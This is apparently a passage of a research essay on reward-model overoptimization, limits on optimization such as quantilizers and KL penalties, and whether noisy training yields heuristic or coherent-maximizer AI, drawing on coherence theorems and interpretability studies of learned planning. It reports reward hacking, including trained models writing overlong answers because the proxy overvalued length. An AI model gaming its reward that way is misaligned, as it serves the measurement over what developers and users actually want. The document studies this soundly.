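Even when errors have light tails, optimizing a proxy hard can make results worse if the size of the error depends on the true value. Suppose that half of all answers are good, worth 1, and half are poor, worth −1. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for poor ones. An answer that scores 3 is then twice as likely to be good as poor, so mild selection helps. But an answer that scores 4 is twice as likely to be poor, and at a score of 5 the odds are 17 to 1 that it is poor, so strong selection does worse than picking at random.

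Gui and colleagues prove that with bell-curve errors of this kind, the winner's value approaches whichever value has the noisiest scores. In one of their simulations that failed this way, the scorer had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so good average accuracy doesn't rule the problem out.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The score's error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and the score is exact otherwise. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from answers in that middle range. As the score required for selection rises, the true value of the selected answers approaches 1, because the best answers in that range are the most likely to score very high. Kwa and colleagues say it approaches 0, but either way it stops growing.

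The error can also be correlated with true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the case where both follow bell curves with mean 0. For a high score, the average true value is about

score × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. With a and b equal to 1 and no covariance, this is half the score, as in the first example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, light tails can be harmful too. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less true value.

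Majka and El-Mhamdi call the Goodhart effect benign if the score stops tracking value among the top scorers but value still rises to its maximum, weak if value stalls below its maximum, and strong if value falls to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished useless from harmful over-optimization and tied the distinction to the error's tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong effect, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when true value is lower, so selecting for a high score mostly selects for low value. Value falls faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the result is.

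### Experiments on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

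They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far a policy (here, the system that produces the answers) has moved from its starting point. It is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes its own outputs. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

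gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the score, also produced a rise and then a fall. Larger proxies did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons all of them were close to guessing.

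Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, since it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether heavy tails could explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They looked at how two open reward models scored random text, and how one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They concluded that the fall probably came from errors that depend on true value, but they couldn't rule out heavy tails in regions they hadn't searched.

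### A pessimistic alternative

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reward model that is accurate on average can still fail. Suppose the reward model gives a worthless answer the top score of 1, but the language model writes that answer only once in 10,000 attempts. If the reward model is otherwise exact, its average squared error is only 0.0001. Yet best-of-n with n = 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of including the worthless answer among its candidates. The paper's upper bound on the loss from best-of-n has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because good answers become more likely to appear, and another that grows with √n, because bad answers with high scores also become more likely to appear.

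Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, picks each answer with probability

original probability × (score − λ) / β

or zero if the score is below λ. The developer chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and all other answers score 0, the worthless answer becomes only 11 times more likely than it was originally, or about one in 900, however many answers the program draws.

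The researchers tested both rules on school mathematics problems, using answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the model without selection.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
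| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model. Across three sets of problems, it did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The setup also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each test but kept n at 8,192.

### Results from 2026

A better reward model can also reduce the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in a best-of-n test with 1,000 prompts and n up to 405. Answers picked using the standard model had the highest scores by its own measure but the lowest gold scores. Answers picked using the Bayesian model had the highest gold scores.

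Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly: with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds only about 37 percent.

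They tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They had 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the best gold score over all values of n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, but √log M fit the larger proxies better. The pattern persisted when noise changed a third of the comparison labels.

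Aouad and colleagues also prove that a proxy can come close to the limit. Their proxy is each answer's expected true value given the comparisons, which a noise-aware maximizer would use. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true value. Over-optimization therefore requires a proxy that doesn't correctly account for its own errors, and a learned reward model isn't guaranteed to account for them correctly.

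In practice, best-of-n often does no harm at moderate n. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy never fell significantly as n increased. When they were given only the answer, one reward model's accuracy on the harder collection peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The fall was no longer significant when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question alone doesn't explain it. In a larger public data set with 32 answers per prompt, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. These tests don't establish what would happen at a much larger n. At n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of scores, and as n increases,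 the selection depends on a smaller and less tested part of the reward model.

### Limits on optimization

A developer who can't correct the proxy can limit how hard the system optimizes it. Such a limit is a heuristic policy, because it deliberately leaves some available computation unused.

One proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor designed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It takes the actions of a trusted source, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the design with a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted source does. With q at 1 percent, a disaster that the source would cause once in a million choices would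 happen at most once in 10,000 with the quantilizer.

In the bell-curve example, a random pick from the top 1 percent has an average true value of 1.88. Adding the rare bonuses lowers this only to 1.72, because just a tenth of the top 1 percent are flawed answers. But the top 0.1 percent are all flawed, so a quantilizer with q set to 0.1 percent would get an average true value of zero. Choosing q therefore requires some idea of how common the flaws are. Best-of-n with a fixed n gives a similar guarantee, since it can make an answer at most n times as likely.

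The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. *when to use quantilization* points out that the method can still work if designers forget to penalize some failures, but not if they overlook mistakes that the people it imitates often make. The protection also weakens over a series of choices. If a system makes ten choices with q at 10 percent, a particular sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

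A more common limit is a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This approach relies on two assumptions: that the proxy is reliable near the reference, and that large gains in score require large departures from it. Kwa and colleagues prove that the second assumption fails when scores have heavy tails. Suppose that one output in a million scores 1,000 or more. A policy that produces such outputs one time in 100 gains about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.08. If one output in a trillion scores a million or more, a policy can gain the same 10 points by producing such outputs one time in 100,000, with a KL divergence of 0.00015. The policy can therefore get a very high score while behaving almost exactly like the reference and being no more useful.

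In Starling, Kwa and colleagues found no comparable way to raise the score with little KL divergence. Using the best text from their search 1 percent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by about 0.02. Capping the score would also remove the heavy tail, but they warn that this can create a new error. If a stock-trading system's rewards were capped, a loss beyond the cap could grow without lowering its reward any further.

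Staying close to the reference policy doesn't help if the proxy is wrong about common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model where every quantity is known exactly. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, unrestricted optimization raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while optimization that is restricted to stay close to the reference ends at 0.60. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the restricted optimization can lower the true reward to 0.04.

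Early stopping ends the optimization before the true value starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It is hard to know when to stop without seeing the true value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a cautious stopping rule that prevented the fall in every case but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Gui and colleagues instead use answers with known correctness to check whether the highest-scoring ones are worse than average, and cap n if they are. This worked on answers they hadn't used to set the cap, but someone has to label the answers first.

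Researchers disagree about whether such limits are worth the lost performance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. With a suitable proxy, a sufficiently constrained agent can still do better than the starting point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization probably isn't a worthwhile safety measure, because it makes a system worse at all its planning, including the harmless parts. It reports better results from a narrower limit, in which training ignores distant outcomes and relies on an overseer's approval of each step.

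### Training as maximization

Unlike best-of-n, which only chooses among a fixed model's answers, training changes the model's weights. Each step of reinforcement learning makes outputs with high measured rewards more likely, so measurement errors affect the model itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the quantity training optimizes is at best a proxy for what the developers want.

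Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. As the model moved away from its starting point, its win rate, judged by GPT-4, followed the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues also point out that ordinary overfitting fits this pattern, because the score on a finite set of examples is a proxy for performance on new ones.

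Training therefore maximizes a noisy measurement, whatever kind of agent it produces. In some of Gao and colleagues' other experiments, the trained models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. "Write more" is a simple rule, but the models learned it because training had maximized a score that overvalued length.

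## Does noise in training favour heuristics over a coherent maximizer?

Training maximizes a noisy measurement, but the system it produces needn't be a maximizer itself. One line of reasoning suggests that noise makes this less likely:

1. When measurements are noisy, heuristics outperform maximizers.
2. Training keeps whatever performs well.
3. So training under noise produces heuristic policies.
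4. Heuristic policies are not coherent maximizers.
5. So AI systems trained under noise are less likely to be coherent maximizers.

If this were right, it would weaken a common account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, in which a very capable system single-mindedly pursues a slightly wrong goal.

### The case for expecting heuristics

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued that acting only to maximize one utility function is an extremely strong constraint that gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He also observed that when language models behave unexpectedly, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Their behaviour often depends on small details, such as the wording of the prompt.

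In a pilot test, Sohl-Dickstein asked acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and machine-learning models. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Among living creatures, organizations and models, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may find a cleverer agent's goals harder to recognize. A less coherent agent could still be more effective. If its total ability tripled while the share it applied consistently fell by half, it would achieve 50 percent more.

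Another version of the idea is that training gives a system many context-dependent habits instead of one goal. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) calls them "contextually activated heuristics" and draws on Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory. In shard theory, values are influences on decisions, active in particular contexts, that reinforcement strengthens or weakens. An AI assistant might learn to double-check figures when a user mentions money, and to be brief when a user seems rushed, without any overall goal that both habits serve. DragonGod's main evidence is that evolution selected mammals for passing on their genes, yet they seem to value play and friendship for their own sake. DragonGod describes the post as low-confidence speculation.

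Neither argument relies on noise. The five steps would add a reason to expect habits even where a system could have learned to maximize.

### Training can learn the correction

Heuristics can beat a naive maximizer, but a noise-aware maximizer with correct assumptions does at least as well as they do. Nobody has to supply those assumptions in advance, because a system can learn the correction from examples. Suppose a program sees many past measurements x together with the true values v, all averaging zero, and looks for the multiplier c that minimizes the average of (v − cx)². The best choice is

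c = average of (v × x) / average of x²

If x is the true value plus independent noise, the shrinkage fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise.

The program would learn a multiplier close to 0.8 for option A, whose measurements had noise of 0.5, and close to 0.2 for option B, whose measurements had noise of 2. Each multiplier would typically be off by about 0.04 with 100 past cases and by about 0.14 with ten. If A's multiplier were right, the program would do worse than the rule that ignores B only if it set B's multiplier above 0.53.

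More data therefore weakens step 1, just as it let regression overtake take-the-best on house prices. However, modern networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, so they can fit the noise in every example. The classical account of bias and variance suggests they should predict badly.

They often predict well, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the hiring firm has measured the ability of 100 past employees, with a typical error of 5 points. It also has 200 independent cues that together determine ability completely, but each matters only a little. The firm picks some of the cues at random and fits their weights by regression. When many sets of weights fit equally well, it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. If ability and the cues follow bell curves, and ability has a variance of 100, the average squared error in predicting a new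 applicant's ability is about:

| Cues used | Ordinary regression | Ridge regression at its best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 108 | 99 |
| 50 | 177 | 93 |
| 90 | 855 | 86 |
| 110 | 828 | 83 |
| 150 | 152 | 75 |
| 200 | 75 | 64 |

With about 100 cues, the weights can barely match all 100 noisy measurements, and they must be huge to do so. With 200 cues, many different sets of weights match the measurements exactly. The set with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the cues, so the noise distorts new predictions less. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019 because the error usually falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The first fall is missing here because every cue is equally weak.

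Noise still matters. If the measurements of past employees had a typical error of 10 instead of 5, ordinary regression with all 200 cues would have an error of 151, worse than guessing the average for everyone, while ridge regression at its best setting would have an error of 78. Shrinkage reduces variance without leaving out any cues, so a system's low variance is no reason to expect it to ignore information.

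Step 1 is more plausible when a system has few relevant examples to learn from, or when its own computation produces noise that it can't reduce.

### Noise in the reward and noise in the world

Step 2 doesn't distinguish noise in the training reward from noise that the finished system faces. Suppose a model can answer some type of question briefly or at length. Brief answers are worth 1.0 and long ones 0.9, but a grader's scores have a random error of about 1. If the grader scores 100 answers of each kind, long answers will get the higher average 24 percent of the time. With 10,000 of each, this will almost never happen. Training usually updates the model as it goes instead of waiting for final averages, but much of the random error still cancels out over many updates.

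A systematic error doesn't cancel out. If the grader also overrates long answers by 0.2, long answers will have the higher average score 76 percent of the time after 100 answers of each kind, and almost always after 10,000. More training then makes the model more likely to wrongly favour long answers.

Neither kind of grading error clearly favours heuristics. Random errors affect the scores of all policies, whether they work by rules or by calculation. Overrating long answers rewards any policy that produces them, including a maximizer that predicts they will score well.

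The noise that could favour a heuristic is in the information the finished policy acts on. The measurement of B remains unreliable however long training lasts, so a policy that relies too heavily on it keeps performing worse. But training can teach the policy to give that measurement a weight of 0.2 instead of ignoring it.

Random grading errors can have a lasting effect in situations that rarely come up in training. Suppose a model compares three equally good options two at a time and learns a preference for each pair separately. The noise then decides each preference like a coin toss. Two of the eight possible sets of preferences are circular, so the model has a 25 percent chance of ending up with one. If it instead learns one score for each option, noise can scramble the order but can't create a cycle. Noisy training can therefore make a system incoherent, but this depends on how the system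 represents its options.

Performing well in training also doesn't determine what a system will pursue afterwards. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly in its reward, but that agents often don't adopt that objective, especially when deployed in a different environment.

### Choosing between rules

A system with many heuristics still has to decide which one to use. Suppose tallying picks the better applicant 80 percent of the time for sales posts and 60 percent for technical posts, while take-the-best has the opposite record. If the two kinds of post are equally common, each rule alone is right 70 percent of the time. A manager can do better by maximizing over rules instead of applicants. If the manager identifies the kind of post correctly 90 percent of the time, and uses the rule with the better record for that kind, the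 manager picks the better applicant 78 percent of the time.

Training can make this choice in advance and leave the system with only a habit, such as "use tallying for sales posts". Step 3 may therefore hold in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, a system that can compare its rules has an advantage over one that can't. Planning can also become a habit, because reinforcement will strengthen it like any other way of making decisions if it has led to high rewards.

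Step 4 is false as a general claim, because some heuristics choose consistently, including any rule that gives each option a fixed score.

Coherence also means little if an observer can describe outcomes in unlimited detail, because even a robot that only twitches then counts as maximizing twitching. Calling a system a coherent maximizer is therefore informative only if we restrict what its utility function can depend on. A chess program that considers only legal moves may have coherent preferences about board positions and none about the rest of the world.

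The inference therefore does not hold in general. Noise may still leave a system with incoherent habits where examples are scarce or its own computation is unreliable, but other pressures could later remove them.

### Money pumps

One such pressure is exploitation. Circular preferences cost a penny in the pizza example. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a dean takes $60 from someone in the same way, by charging for swaps between job contracts. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents who can be exploited like this, so the survivors look like maximizers even if nobody designed them to be.

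Inconsistent preferences can lead to losses even without an opponent to exploit them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences among three cities wastes time on taxi rides. It also shows that inconsistent prices can be as wasteful as circular preferences. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples.

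Noise can make an agent exploitable even if its underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose two options are equally good, but an agent compares them afresh each time, with bell-curve noise, and pays a penny to switch whenever the other one looks better. It will pay on about half of all offers. A simple rule of thumb makes its behaviour more consistent. If it switches only when the other option looks better by at least two standard deviations of the noise, it will pay on about 2 percent of offers.

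Selection against exploitable preferences might be weak, though, because someone has to discover the inconsistency and be in a position to profit from it. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Consistent preferences also don't protect anyone against fraud, threats or better-informed traders. An AI developer might therefore gain more from improving a system's knowledge of markets than from removing its last few preference cycles.

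### Does any theorem show that competent agents must maximize?

AI safety researchers often cited theorems as showing that an agent will pursue dominated strategies (ones that leave it worse off than an available alternative by its own standards) unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the cited theorems, found that none of them implies this, and argued that no such theorem exists.

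The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem both derive a utility function from preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and neither involves losses. Dutch book arguments do involve bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it already assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley focused on completeness. Suppose someone can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If it doesn't, they have a gap in their preferences. They might turn down the egg for the album, and then face a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Since they have no preference between those either, they could end up with the egg minus a dollar when they could have had the egg without losing the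 dollar.

They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After turning down the egg, they would have to take the album. Thornley showed that this policy never forces an agent that can foresee its later options to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could do so only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left C, which is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw only options worse than A would have taken A.

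Some critics considered this a quarrel over the word "theorem". One of them proved that if an agent can put a price on every swap and can't be money-pumped, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that having no cycles doesn't make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. An agent that can price every swap also already has no gaps in its preferences, so the proof doesn't explain why an agent with gaps must close them.

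Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes that options the agent can no longer reach don't affect what is rational now. Even if that assumption is right about rationality, using the argument to predict how AI systems will behave requires a different one, that advanced systems won't take their past choices into account. A system with a good memory could easily do this.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps in an agent's preferences still lead it to play dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) disputes this with proofs. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses, from the plans it now finds acceptable, one that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. Agents that follow this rule avoid sure losses and don't pass up sure gains, including in a broad class of cases with uncertain outcomes.

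Another worry is that each choice closes a gap in the agent's preferences, until the agent behaves as if they were complete. Petersen compares this to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could still have chosen either at the outset. Petersen also proves a permanent limit on how many gaps agents close when they encounter options they hadn't foreseen. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that the rule merely makes the agent close the gaps at the very beginning, when it picks its plan.

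The continuity axiom is also hard to justify by appeal to sure losses. An agent violates it if it would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, whether one in ten or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but it is not a sure loss, because the agent gets some safety for its penny. The risk of exploitation is therefore a reason to expect advanced systems to have fewer cyclic preferences, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have a single complete utility function.

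### What a world model does and doesn't imply

Broad competence may require more than a collection of simple rules. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A goal can consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or offer a choice between several such sequences. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From this agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

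√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a robot's gripper works on 80 percent of attempts. An observer asks the robot to commit to one of two goals: at most 7 successes in the next ten attempts, or at least 8. The robot has a 68 percent chance of getting at least 8, so a competent robot commits to that goal. If the goals are instead at most 8 or at least 9, it has a 62 percent chance of getting at most 8, so it commits to the lower range. From where the robot switches, the observer can infer that the gripper works about 80 percent of the time.

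An agent reveals the probability more precisely when its goals are longer. If δ is 0.1, the formula allows an error of 6 percentage points for goals with 101 subgoals and about 2 points for goals with 1,001. With 1,001 subgoals, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would reveal the probability to within 6 points.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half. So an agent whose choices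 are noisy must still have learned a model if it is competent enough.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) for agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. A thermostat has no causal world model. In an example from Levine, a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater makes a cold room colder.

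These results limit how much information a general agent can ignore. It could still rely on heuristics, but together those heuristics would have to contain accurate information about how its environment works. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a utility function of its own. The observer supplies the goal, and the same robot will aim for at least 8 successes or at most 8, depending on which goal it is given. The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the axioms of expected utility theory, which current agents don't satisfy.

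An observer generally can't work out both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. Someone carrying an umbrella may expect rain and dislike getting wet, or expect sun and want shade.

### Search at run time and self-revision

A world model makes it easier to turn a collection of habits into a planner. Once a system can predict the results of its actions, a developer can add a loop that proposes several plans, scores each one and carries out the best. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that this is always possible, although it may be inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea.

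Extra computing power can make such a planner more consistent. Suppose one plan is truly better than another by 0.5 points, and each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner evaluates each plan once, two separate runs will disagree about which is better 46 percent of the time. Averaging 16 evaluations per plan reduces this to 14 percent, and averaging 64 reduces it to 0.5 percent. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so the planner may just become more consistent in choosing the wrong plan.

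A system might also revise itself. Another commenter on the same post expects agents to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about, but not to turn themselves into maximizers of a single utility function, because that would go against their existing preferences. Removing a cycle also goes against existing preferences. A system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has to drop or reverse one of those preferences. If its new version prefers A to C, that version may pay to swap C for A, which the original would see as paying for something worse.

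DragonGod asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into expected-utility maximizers, and argues that agents with changeable values wouldn't modify themselves this way. A commenter points out that an agent that refuses the pill could still build a separate system that maximizes. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer directly, and that processes such as training don't produce them. The commenter responds that people or AI systems may learn how within a few years. Whether they then built one would depend on their goals and abilities, and noise in an AI system's own training needn't prevent it from doing so.

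## Do trained networks contain rules of thumb or search?

Richens and colleagues proved that a broadly capable agent must have learned how its environment works, but the agent may not use that knowledge to plan. Behaviour alone often can't show whether it does, because a large enough set of rules can produce the same moves as a planner. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal computation.

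### Reading and changing a network's activity

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some fact from them alone.

A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but the network may not use it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and then showed them boards that can't arise in a legal game. Probes separated these from legal boards perfectly, yet the models kept proposing ordinary moves.

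Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs that call for different outputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. They can also set activations to zero, or add a pattern that a probe has linked to a concept. Any change to the activations can disrupt the output, so a good experiment compares the result with that of a random change of the same size or a patch from an unrelated input.

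### Arithmetic, board games and street maps

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used such interventions to study how four language models do arithmetic such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely.

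Together, rules this coarse can still produce an exact answer. Suppose a second neuron favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number between 150 and 180 that fits both rules is 158, so the network can reach the exact answer although no neuron has done the subtraction.

Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 percent. Other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched the sum brought accuracy close to zero. This happened at every stage of training the researchers checked, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier, more general procedure.

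The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people can recognize. These models read a number like 226 as a single unit, and a model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to school arithmetic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. Each sum has one exact answer, so heuristics can evidently form even when the task contains no noise.

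A set of rules can also form a model of the world. Othello-GPT is a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the rules or a board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes recovered the full board from its activations, and when researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes later work which found that Othello-GPT relies on many separate heuristics and that its model of the game is fragmented.

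*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) developed a way to measure such fragmentation. A model with a correct map of a city should allow the same next turns after any two routes that end at the same corner, and it should be able to tell apart routes that end at different corners. Models that gave good taxi directions had incoherent maps by these standards, and their directions became unreliable when there were detours.

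### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network gives every legal move a probability after a single pass through its layers, and the paper tests whether those probabilities depend on later moves. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

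Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time and looked at the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one middle layer, patching that square would typically lower a 50 percent probability for the correct first move to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37 percent, excluding squares directly involved in the first move or in the patch. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

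This shows Leela looking ahead along one line of play (its own move, the reply and its next move) in puzzles chosen because they were hard. It doesn't show Leela comparing several lines, which is what search usually means. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers alternatives and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in determining Leela's move.

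Leela also had unusual help, because it learned by imitating the results of search by an earlier model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning in an agent without that help. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It learned by trial and error, with no planner or explicit model of the game.

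Using probes on the agent's activations, the researchers could predict which way it would later push a box off each square. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which the agent extended from both ends. Some routes covered the whole solution. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

They then built levels with one short route and one long route, and changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

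| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

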